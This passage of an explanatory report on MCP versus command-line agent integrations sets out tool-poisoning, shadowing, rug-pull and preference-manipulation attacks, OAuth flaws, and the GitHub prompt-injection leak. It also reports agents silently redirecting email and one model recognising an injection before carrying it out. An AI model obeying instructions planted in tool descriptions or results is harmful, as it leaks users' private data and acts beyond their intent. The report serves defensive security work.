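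Scores from different sources aren't directly comparable. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* lists Opus 4.8 at 82.2% in Anthropic's own set-up and about 77.8% in the Chinese company Z.AI's. This difference of more than four points comes from the evaluation, not the model, and is larger than most of the differences between interfaces in the study by Shi and colleagues.

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) looks much harder. It tested 24 models on 750 tasks in July, and their scores ranged from 7% to 51%. For 31% of the tasks, no model succeeded. Scores are low partly because a model must succeed on all three attempts at a task. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 80% of the time would score 51%, which would put the best model here fairly close to the leaders on *MCP-Atlas*. Even so, an agent that fails one time in five is a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

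Neither benchmark includes agents with a shell or direct API access. The rise from 44.5% to 87.2% on *MCP-Atlas* shows that models have become much better at using MCP tools, but they may have improved just as much with `curl`.

The servers in such tests also tend to be better than average. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, notes that researchers usually pick popular or hand-selected servers, or repair servers until they start. In a random sample of 400 servers from a registry, 58.8% of tools lacked the optional safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in a curated set. A developer who installs an unfamiliar server should therefore expect worse results than the benchmarks show.

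### Building and maintaining the connection

None of these experiments measured whether a shared protocol saves developers work, which was the main argument for having one. Mak and colleagues wrote 60 tools by hand, and Hou and colleagues generated commands for 253, but neither team says how long this took. The experiments also didn't measure how many hours it takes to set up safe credentials and an isolated environment for an agent with a shell.

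Labour costs can easily outweigh the differences in running cost. In Scale's test, using commands saved $1.40 per run with GPT-5.5. If a developer needed a week to build and test the commands, at a cost of $2,800, it would take 2,000 such runs to recover that cost. For a few dozen jobs a month, whichever interface already exists is the better choice.

Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, list maintenance among their 14 points of comparison and related costs, and credit MCP with a saving of about 70%. They attribute this claim to the consulting firm BCG and ran no experiment of their own. Their model of total cost, in which MCP becomes cheaper at around five users, is based on assumptions about infrastructure and compliance rather than records from companies that tried both.

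The experiments also used fixed versions of the software they tested. Bechard and colleagues fixed the version of each MCP server, and Mak and colleagues used a snapshot from June 2026. This is good practice for a controlled comparison, but it excludes the changes that make integrations hard to maintain. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers, about 18 per server. To find out which interface works better as software changes, a researcher would have to run agents through months of such updates, along with changes to `gh` and the underlying APIs, and record every failure and the hours spent on repairs.

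The closest evidence concerns agents that do part of the integration work themselves. Bechard and colleagues let the agent with a shell keep notes between tasks, such as which API field corresponds to a label on the screen. On ServiceNow, its average cost fell from $0.78 to $0.44 per task, and its completion rate rose by 3.4 percentage points. On GitLab, whose API was already familiar to the model, costs rose slightly. Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to save reusable scripts and found no detectable gain in score and usually a small increase in token use. Notes seem to help when an API is unfamiliar and similar tasks recur, which is also when a developer would consider writing an adapter.

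## Tool descriptions as a route for attack

The comparisons of MCP with command lines all used servers whose authors had no reason to mislead the agent. A developer who installs a stranger's server can't count on that. The risk lies in the tool descriptions, and the argument for it has three premises:

- A model has to read a tool's description to use the tool.
- The server's author writes the description.
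- The model has no reliable way to separate documentation from instructions.

If all of these are true, whoever wrote a connected server can influence the model before it calls any of the server's tools.

### Testing the premises

A model needs some description of a tool because it never sees the code. Most of these attacks also require the model to read the descriptions of tools it isn't going to use, which happens in any host that sends the whole catalogue with every request. In a host with tool search, a malicious description reaches the model only when a search returns it, although its author can write it to match many searches.

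Hosts usually pass on the tool author's description unchanged, though they could reword it. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of eleven agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build hosts. None checked descriptions for instructions, limited their length or compared them with earlier versions. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, implementers should distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they trust the server, but the protocol itself can't enforce this.

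Good tool documentation is full of instructions, such as the line in `create_refund` that says to use it after `find_order`, and the shop wants the model to follow them. A malicious author can write in the same style, and MCP has no way to mark which sentences are safe to obey. Willison wrote in April 2025 that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". The best models now resist nearly all the published attacks, but his description still fits many other models fairly well.

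A malicious description can influence the agent, but the host can still refuse the resulting call. The damage also depends on what the agent's other tools can do.

### Copying documentation by hand

A sceptic could object that developers run the same risk without MCP. Someone who writes an integration by hand may paste the service's documentation into the tool description, along with any instruction hidden in it. An agent that runs a program with `--help` also reads text by the program's author. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to deepset, the company that makes the Haystack framework, it took a similar view. It expects users to vet an MCP server as they would any other third-party API.

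The objection is correct that the text is just as dangerous when a developer pastes it, so MCP didn't create the weakness. But a developer who pastes the text has a chance to notice a sentence about reading password files, and even one who doesn't read it has a copy that stays the same until somebody edits it. MCP delivers descriptions automatically, so the text can reach the model without anyone at the shop reading it, and the server can send a different description tomorrow.

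### Four kinds of attack

Suppose the shop also connects a free parcel-tracking server, whose author turns out to be dishonest.

| Attack | What the author does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool poisoning | Puts instructions to the model in a tool's name, description or schema | The tracking tool asks for the customer's whole order record in a `notes` parameter |
| Interference with another server's tools | Writes a description that changes how the model uses a trusted tool | The tracking tool's description gives a false rule about which charge `create_refund` should refund |
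| Change after approval, or "rug pull" | Publishes a harmless definition and replaces it later | The false refund rule appears a month after the shop approved the server |
| Preference manipulation | Words a description so that models choose the tool over its rivals | The model stops using the carrier's own tracking tool |

These categories overlap. Interference is a form of tool poisoning, but it works without the model calling the malicious tool, so a log of the agent's calls contains only calls to trusted tools. A rug pull is defined by its timing and can deliver any of the other attacks.

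The terms also vary between papers. Many researchers call interference "shadowing". In *SMCP*, Hou and colleagues use "cross-server shadowing" for overlapping tool definitions that lead an agent to call the attacker's tool instead of a trusted one.

Preference manipulation is the hardest to define, because it may contain no instruction that looks malicious. *MCP-DPT* (2026) gives the example "recommended for all tasks". *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case involving Context7 and Exa, two servers that look up programming documentation. In its tool description, Exa promised the "highest quality" and urged models to use the tool for any task involving code. A model could then call Exa's tool even when the user had asked for Context7.

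Ye and colleagues class this as an implicit attack, but it could equally be ordinary marketing. Honest improvements to a tool's description also make agents select it more often, as happened when Wang and colleagues removed defects from real servers' descriptions. A high selection rate is therefore poor evidence of an attack, and whether the description's claims are true matters more.

### The demonstrations of April 2025

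The term "tool poisoning attack" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. The security company used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to test two malicious versions of a tool that adds numbers.

In one test, the tool's description told the model to read the user's MCP configuration file and a private login key, put them in an extra text parameter, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. The agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid most of the arguments, including the key.

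The other test added a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The adding tool's description contained a false technical reason for sending all email to the attacker's address. Although the user had named a different recipient, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address and didn't mention the change.

Invariant Labs, which sold security products for agents, showed that the attacks were possible but didn't report how often they worked. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) later tested the same kind of interference in three coding hosts, Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and found that it succeeded with most combinations of host and model. By default, every host in that study except Cline showed users only a short summary of each call.

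### How often the attacks succeed

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of attacks through tool descriptions. The researchers took the tools of 45 real MCP servers, added a tool with a poisoned description to each catalogue and gave the model an ordinary request. An attack counted as a success if the model used one of the legitimate tools to follow the instructions in the poisoned description, such as reading a private key before creating a file. The researchers recorded the models' calls but did not confirm any actual harm.

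Across 20 model configurations, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and most often (72.8%) against OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. Attack texts borrowed from tests of injection through tool results almost never worked when placed in a tool description. Those texts were bare commands, whereas the successful descriptions were worded like rules, with a condition and a reason.

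*MCPTox* also reported that more capable models were often easier to attack, because they follow instructions better. Newer results don't support this as a general rule. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in the eleven frameworks and through OpenAI's API without a framework. Each agent had a legitimate server with five tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server recorded anything the agent sent to the attacker's address. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but it varied enormously between models:

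| Model | Successful attacks | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 of 533 | 44.1% |
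| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company has invested in training its models to resist such attacks.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it makes few tool calls of any kind. This may partly explain why attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more than 60% of the time in *MCPTox* but only 3.6% of the time in the later study. The later study didn't measure how often agents completed tasks without an attack, so it can't rule this out. The explanation is less likely for Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

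The 2,113 attacks counted as successful varied widely in severity. In 255 of them, or 2.8% of all valid runs, the recording server received the planted secret. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In most of the rest, the agent called the malicious server's own tools, which made no web request in the experiment. A real attacker would have received whatever the model put in those calls, so 2.8% is a minimum for the rate of data theft.

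The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a trusted tool's name. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, but only because it rarely completed the outgoing calls the model requested. The developers hadn't designed either behavior to stop poisoned descriptions.

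Even Fable 5's 0.4% isn't a safe estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed. The scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data, and an attacker can keep rewording a description until it works. The runs were also too early to include the leading models of December 2026.

### An approval that Cursor never rechecked

In Cursor, an MCP host, a project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once, tied that approval to the entry's name, and did not ask again if the command changed.

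The attack took four steps:

1. An attacker with write access to a shared project added an entry with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opened the project and approved the entry.
3. The attacker kept the name but replaced the command with one that gave remote access to the colleague's computer.
4. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and ran it again every time the colleague opened the project.

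Researchers at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix 13 days later. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now requires new approval. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation as of August 2025.

The attacker here changed a start-up command, not a tool description, so the attack didn't depend on the model. But a host has the same weakness if it approves a server by name and then accepts whatever descriptions the server sends. The Model Context Protocol's security advice for tools contains no recommendation that clients compare definitions or seek approval again when they change.

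### Pinning and signing

Pinning means offering the model only tool definitions that match a reviewed copy, as the shop could do to catch renamed parameters. It stops rug pulls that alter a definition, but it doesn't help if the reviewer missed a malicious instruction in the original. Even a typo fix interrupts work with a request for approval, and users who see many of these requests may start approving them without reading them.

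Shaikh and Montaruli reported rug pulls to the maintainers of an MCP SDK, who rejected the report and replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls". Reviewing calls can catch an email to the wrong address if the host shows the address. It's less useful against a false rule about refunds, because the resulting call contains a real charge identifier and looks normal.

Signing addresses a different problem. If Acorn Pay signed its tool definitions, a host could detect changes made by an impostor or by a gateway along the way. MCP's tool definitions have no field for a signature, so signing them would require an addition to the protocol. A signature also can't show that the signer is honest. The parcel-tracking server's author could sign the poisoned description and every later version of it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) makes a similar point about code, that a correctly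 signed release can work as advertised and still contain hidden functions.

### Scanning

Scanners check tool descriptions for suspicious text before they reach the model. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flagged instruction-like phrases, encoded text and descriptions over 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, all through the phrase check. It missed the other 25, which used methods such as placing the attack outside the description, wording it as a policy or writing it in another language.

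The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those only recommended another tool on the same server, which a good description may need to do. If one description in 1,000 were malicious and the scanner performed as it did in this test, it would raise about 160 false alarms for every attack it caught.

More sophisticated detectors can fail too. Ye and colleagues report that DataSentinel, which uses a language model to detect instructions in a text, didn't stop ToolHijacker, an attack that automatically optimises tool descriptions so that agents select the attacker's tool. Scanners that read only the description are unlikely to detect preference manipulation, because they can't check whether a tool described as the "most accurate" really is.

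### Showing users the full text

Invariant Labs recommended that hosts show users the complete descriptions and mark which parts the model receives. This would have exposed the instructions in its own demonstrations to anyone who read them. But the definitions for a large server run to thousands of tokens, and few people will read that much before connecting the server. Someone who doesn't know how the payment service works may also find a false rule about refunds plausible.

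The approval screen can also omit text that the model receives, because some Unicode characters are invisible when displayed. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines this gap. The gap may matter more for reviewers than for current models, since Shaikh and Montaruli's Unicode-encoded attack failed in all 209 valid runs. A host can close the gap by removing such characters or making them visible.

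### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from its operator and user over text from other sources. StruQ and SecAlign do this by fine-tuning a model to ignore instructions inside text marked as untrusted. But Ye and colleagues report that both also failed against ToolHijacker.

Tool descriptions are hard to place in such a ranking. The model needs them to learn, for example, that `amount` is in cents, but if it treats them like instructions from the shop, the parcel-tracking server can set rules for refunds. The shop needs to limit their scope, so that a description can explain its own tool but can't change how the model uses tools from other servers. Even this limit wouldn't stop a tool from requesting private data through its own parameters.

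Training is nevertheless the defence with the best results so far, if it explains the difference between Nova Pro's 49.7% and Fable 5's 0.4%. A shop can benefit by choosing a resistant model, but it has to repeat its tests whenever the model's developer updates it.

### Writing descriptions from the code

TrustDesc, a system by Ye and colleagues, replaces the tool author's description altogether. It extracts the code behind each tool, deletes the comments and has a language model write a new description. An agent then tests the description's claims, and TrustDesc removes any that fail. In one case, the draft said that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. Testing produced an error, so TrustDesc corrected the description.

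The researchers tested this on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. Agents completed 87.7% of 208 tasks with the new descriptions, averaged over the four models that wrote them, compared with 84.1% with the originals. With Gemini 3 Flash, writing a description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds. Replacing the author's wording did not make the tools harder to use, at least on this sample.

It also helped agents avoid inferior tools. Given a choice between an original tool and a copy with one feature disabled, an agent chose the copy 18.8% of the time. It chose copies without security checks 41.6% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

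An attacker can respond by putting misleading names in the code. Over 15 rounds, the attacker's success rate ranged from 44.7% to 67.4%. Ye and colleagues consider the system resilient because the rate didn't rise steadily, but the attacks still succeeded often. The system also assumes that other defences have already caught any overt instructions in the code.

TrustDesc needs the source code, so the researchers excluded servers that ran remotely. The shop couldn't use it on Stripe's hosted server, or on a parcel-tracking server that runs on its author's machines. For those servers, the shop can write its own descriptions and have the host substitute them, but this brings back some of the work the protocol was supposed to save.

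## Permissions: whose authority a tool call carries

Even a tool with an honest description can do harm if the agent calls it for the wrong person. Before the shop's assistant refunds a charge, someone has to settle three separate matters:

- Authentication: who is calling. Here it is the shop's assistant, acting for a support worker.
- Authorisation: what that caller may do, such as refund charges made at this shop.
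- Intent: what the user wanted, which was to refund order 1042.

Software can check the first two with a credential and a list of permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish that an agent may take a particular action for a particular person. Intent is harder to check because it exists only in the conversation and in the user's head.

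### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate rights for someone else. Papers on agents, such as *AgentCap* (2026), take the term from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. Hardy's deputy was a compiler with permission to write to a system directory that held a billing file. A user who had no right to change that file told the compiler to save debugging output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

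An agent can make this mistake when a user asks for something they aren't allowed to have. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks for everyone's salary, when the agent's own account can read the personnel database. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs, the condition is

(*user*, *resource*) ∉ *R* and (*agent*, *resource*) ∈ *R*

The shop has the same problem if its assistant can read every order and a customer asks about someone else's order. The remedy is to check each call against the user's permissions instead of the agent's.

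That remedy fails when the user does have the right and an outsider's text leads the agent to exercise it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Prompt injection works this way, and the call passes a check of the user's permissions.

### Keys, shells and OAuth tokens

The three ways of connecting to a payment service usually give the agent different rights:

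| | API key in the shop's code | Shell on the user's computer | Remote MCP server with OAuth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose rights the agent uses | The shop's, for every customer | The user's, across files and logged-in services | The user's at one service, within the permissions granted |
| What narrows them | The developer's code, or a restricted key | A sandbox or approval rules | Scopes and the server's own checks |
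| What a thief could do | Use the key until someone replaces it | Reach whatever the user can reach | Use the token at one server until it expires |

The key in the first column isn't always the riskiest choice. A `submit_refund` tool that takes no parameters gives the model less power than an OAuth token that covers refunds in general.

A shell grants an agent the most authority by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the usual choices as approving each command, running the agent in a sandbox that needs configuring for each new capability, or skipping permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

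MCP doesn't guarantee the third column either. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes OAuth optional and says that a server running as a local process should take its credentials from its environment, which often means an API key again. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 30.45% used OAuth, 29% used a fixed token or key, and the rest had no authentication.

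### Connecting to a server with OAuth

OAuth involves an authorisation server, which logs the user in and issues tokens. It may belong to the service or to a separate identity company. Suppose a support worker connects the shop's assistant to Acorn Pay for the first time. Under the July 2026 rules, the connection proceeds like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. Acorn Pay's server refuses it and says where to find its authorisation details:

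```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://acornpay.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource", scope="refunds:read"
```

2. The client fetches that file, which names the authorisation server that Acorn Pay trusts. It then fetches the authorisation server's own details and records its identifier, called the issuer.
3. The client identifies itself, preferably by giving a web address where a file describes it. This lets a host use a service that it has never registered with.
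4. The client generates a random secret and opens the authorisation server's login page in the browser. It sends a hash of the secret, the permissions it wants (scopes) and a `resource` value that names Acorn Pay's MCP server. The support worker logs in and consents.
5. The browser returns to the client with a one-time code. After checking the issuer, the client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. Someone who intercepts only the code can't use it, a protection known as PKCE.
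6. The client repeats its request with the token and includes the token in every later request. Each time, the server checks that the token is still valid, names this server as its destination and covers the operation.

If the assistant later tries to issue a refund, the server can return a 403 error that names the missing scope, such as `refunds:write`. The client then asks the support worker to approve a new token. The client should request the old scopes along with the new one, so permissions tend to accumulate. If the server names no scope in step 1, the client requests every scope the server advertises, which may be far more than the job needs.

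Scopes are also coarse. `refunds:write` doesn't limit refunds to one customer or to $50. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against treating a scope as sufficient without authorisation logic on the server, so Acorn Pay would have to enforce such limits itself.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the July changes introduced no fundamentally new authorisation concepts. A developer could use OAuth in a hand-written integration and get the same protection. MCP adds a standard way for a client to find the right login system and request a suitable token, without separate code for each service.

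### Why servers mustn't pass tokens on

Suppose Acorn Pay and the parcel-tracking server trust the same authorisation server. If a token doesn't name its destination, the tracker's dishonest author could take the token the shop sends and present it to Acorn Pay. The `resource` value is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the authorisation server writes the destination into the token and Acorn Pay checks it. Clients must send the value even to authorisation servers that ignore it.

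An honest server can also undermine this protection. Acorn Pay's MCP server may need to call a card processor, and the easiest way would be to forward the shop's token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this. The processor would have to accept tokens meant for Acorn Pay, so a client could take its token straight to the processor and bypass Acorn Pay's limits. Anyone who broke into the processor could also use the forwarded tokens at Acorn Pay. The processor's records might show the shop as the caller, which would make an incident harder to investigate. Acorn Pay's server must therefore obtain a separate token for the processor.

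Using separate tokens can reintroduce the confused deputy problem if the server handles consent badly. Suppose Acorn Pay's server uses one client identity at an accounting service for all its users. The support worker approves this once, and the accounting service sets a cookie so it needn't ask again. An attacker registers a new client with Acorn Pay's server, gives their own return address and sends the support worker a link. When the worker opens it, the accounting service finds the cookie and skips its consent page. Acorn Pay's server then sends the resulting code to the attacker, who can use the accounting service as the support worker. To prevent this, a server that shares one client identity among its users must get the user's consent for each new client before it contacts the other service.

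### What the issuer check prevents

A host may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to send them a code from an honest one:

1. The support worker connects the parcel-tracking server. The client records the attacker's authorisation server as the issuer.
2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to Acorn Pay's real login page, where the support worker consents.
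3. Acorn Pay's authorisation server returns a genuine code to the client.
4. The client still has the attacker's server on record, so it sends the code there, together with the PKCE secret. The attacker exchanges both for a token at Acorn Pay.

PKCE can't prevent this because the client hands over the secret. Model Context Protocol explains that the `resource` value doesn't help either when the attacker intercepts the request before it reaches the honest server.

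Under the July revision, the client must compare the `iss` value in the response with the issuer it recorded. In step 3, `iss` names Acorn Pay's authorisation server, so the client rejects the response and never sends the code. The maintainers consider this attack more common in MCP because one client connects to many servers.

The check still depends on the honest authorisation server. If that server neither sends `iss` nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect a future revision to make `iss` mandatory.

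### How well servers implement OAuth

Zhou and colleagues tested the login process of 119 remote MCP servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. On 114 servers, an anonymous caller could register a client with any return address. An attacker could then send a victim a login link and receive the authorization code if the victim approved. On 81 servers, a client could omit or weaken PKCE. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show where the code would go.

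These rates cover only MCP servers that use OAuth with dynamic client registration, an older way for clients to identify themselves that the July revision deprecates. Most of the flaws in return addresses came from that method. The researchers also had to exclude 316 deployments with strict company access controls, which may be better protected. The problem also exists outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one threat unaddressed. The study shows that a server can advertise OAuth and still leave out the checks that make it safe.

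### The GitHub case of May 2025

A perfect OAuth implementation would not have prevented the best-known leak through an MCP server. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository (`pacman`, a Pac-Man game) and several private ones. They then connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's official MCP server.

Anyone can file an issue on a public repository. The researchers filed one complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition and asking the reader to look through all the author's repositories and add a chapter about them. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue and the private repositories, then opened a public pull request on `pacman`. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South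 America.

Each step passed the checks that a protocol can make:

| What the agent did | Did the account have permission? | Could the call be valid under its schema? | Did the user want it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the issues on `pacman` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the private repositories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published their contents on `pacman` | Yes | Yes | No |

The credential belonged to the right user and went to the right server. The schema could not identify the right repository, just as it could not identify the right charge to refund. Invariant Labs therefore called the problem architectural rather than a flaw in the server's code. Unlike tool poisoning, the attack did not require a malicious server, because the instruction arrived in an ordinary tool result.

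*mcp-security-workshop* (sammorrowdrums, 2026) documents similar attacks that researchers have carried out through other services. A Jira ticket led Cursor to leak login tokens, and text from a web application led an agent to transfer ownership of the application to the attacker. The security company CyberArk also placed effective malicious instructions in error messages, resources and logs, so a host that screens only tool descriptions misses most routes of attack.

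### What would have stopped the leak

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. GitHub's server supplied all three, and removing any one would have prevented the leak.

With a credential limited to `pacman`, the agent might still have followed the instructions in the issue, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private data in the other repositories. Read-only access to everything would have blocked the pull request instead, although another connected server, such as one for email, might have given the agent another way to send the data out. Narrow access is safer, but somebody has to choose the repositories before the work begins, and people often grant access to everything to avoid choosing again.

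Limiting each session to one repository would achieve much the same without a new credential for each job. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls and stops the agent if they differ. A session here is a conversation with the agent, so the July removal of protocol sessions doesn't affect the rule, but the host or a gateway has to keep the history of calls. The rule would have stopped the agent when it turned from `pacman` to a private repository, but it would also stop an agent that a programmer had asked to copy a fix between two of their own projects.

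A data-flow rule can be more permissive. It might let the agent read any repository but forbid it to publish anything after reading a private one. Under that rule, the programmer could have copied the fix between private projects, but the agent couldn't have opened the pull request on `pacman`. Claude Code's automatic review now checks whether a pull request's destination is public or private before the agent sends it.

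Such a rule works by withdrawing permission to publish. If the user needs the agent to read private material and publish some of it, such as release notes, permissions alone can't separate the acceptable text from the rest. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves more generally that no permission monitor can prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders if it ignores the content and quantity of data. Something has to inspect the text, which is hard to do reliably. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning calls that involve public repositories for credentials such as access tokens, but the scan would probably have missed a salary or a plan to move abroad.

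GitHub's other defence keeps malicious instructions from reaching the agent. In the lockdown mode that GitHub (2025) introduced in December, agents see content in a public repository only if it comes from someone with permission to change the code. This would have hidden the researchers' issue, so changes to the server can help considerably, although Invariant Labs had argued that GitHub alone couldn't fix the problem that way. However, lockdown would also have hidden every other bug report from the public, and the user had asked to see the open issues. GitHub lists sorting public issues among the jobs for which users may turn lockdown off.

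Lockdown mode later had its own confused deputy problem. When several people shared the server over HTTP, versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 checked every later user's access with the first user's credentials, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026). Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* warns that one user's model could therefore receive an outsider's text because of what another user was allowed to see.

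Models have also become better at ignoring such instructions. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on agents with tools and a browser. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with Claude Code's automatic review, and 0.09% did with permission checks off. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 5.83% with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. Anthropic commissioned the test. The attacks were tuned to an older Claude model, so attacks tuned to the current ones may succeed more often, though limits on permissions still hold when a model is fooled.

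### Are handles the new target?

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July change from sessions to handles made a new attack possible. A session identifier was sent in a header that the model normally didn't see, whereas a handle is text in the conversation. A malicious Jira ticket could therefore include an instruction for the agent to reveal the handle, and anyone who received the handle could use it.

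Kale is right that handles are more exposed, but a handle works as a credential only if the server lets it. Model Context Protocol prohibits servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing data under both the user's identity and the handle, for example:

`user_17:bsk_a1b2c3`

The server takes `user_17` from the verified token, not from the model's arguments. If an attacker logged in as `user_52` sends `bsk_a1b2c3`, the server looks for `user_52:bsk_a1b2c3` and finds nothing. The same lookup stops an attacker from planting their own basket's handle in a victim's conversation to collect whatever the victim's agent adds to it.

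Binding a handle to an identity requires the server to authenticate users, and it can't distinguish between the shop's support workers if they all share one account. If agents working for different people need a common basket, the server needs a list of permitted users instead of a single owner. Binding also doesn't stop an injected instruction from making the victim's own agent misuse the victim's own handle, because the identity and the handle still match.

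Kale reports no actual theft of a handle, and stolen session identifiers were already a known risk under earlier revisions. The July revision has made careless servers easier to exploit, but following the guidance protects a server against theft by other users.

### Do confirmation prompts work?

A person who reads each call could, in principle, supply the missing check on intent. OAuth consent doesn't provide this check because, as *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out, the user gives it once and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. Hosts therefore often ask again before individual calls. Claude Desktop did so by default at the time of the GitHub demonstration, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

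The best evidence on how carefully people read permission prompts comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic review blocked 89% of the same commands.

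The testers knew they were taking part in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The prompts were for commands in Claude Code, not for MCP calls. Anthropic also published the study to justify making automatic review the default. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful in real work for prompts to be a dependable defence, and the fall over a session suggests that asking more often makes prompts less dependable. A malicious server can exploit this by sending so many requests that the user turns the prompts off.

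People seem to pay more attention when a prompt requires a real decision. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A support worker can answer "Refund $10.99 to the card ending 4242?", especially if the prompt appears only for refunds. In the GitHub case, a prompt to approve a pull request would have looked routine. A warning that the pull request contained text from private repositories would have been more useful, but the host could show that only if it tracked where the text came from.

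## Where servers come from: malicious packages, exposed servers and shared flaws

Permissions and approval prompts control which calls an agent can make, but not what a server's code does when it receives a call. If a support worker approves an email to a customer, the server can send it and also send a copy to someone else.

Servers cause this kind of harm for three reasons, which need different responses:

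- The server is malicious, so users have to remove it.
- The server is honest but has a flaw. Its maintainers have to fix it, and users have to install the fix.
- The flaw is in software that many servers and hosts share, such as an SDK. One repair could protect everyone, but people may disagree about whose code needs repairing.

### The false Postmark server

Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies, maintains its own MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 an unrelated developer put a copy on npm under the name `postmark-mcp`. Koi, a security company, found that version 1.0.16 had an extra line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer's address. The agent called the tool with the right recipient and got an ordinary success message. The tool's description didn't need to change, so neither a model that resists malicious instructions nor a check on tool definitions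 would have helped.

Koi estimated that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 300 organisations, or 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads, were actively using the package and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi, which sells a product that detects such packages, calls this a guess. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads at 1,643, and some of those may have come from automated systems.

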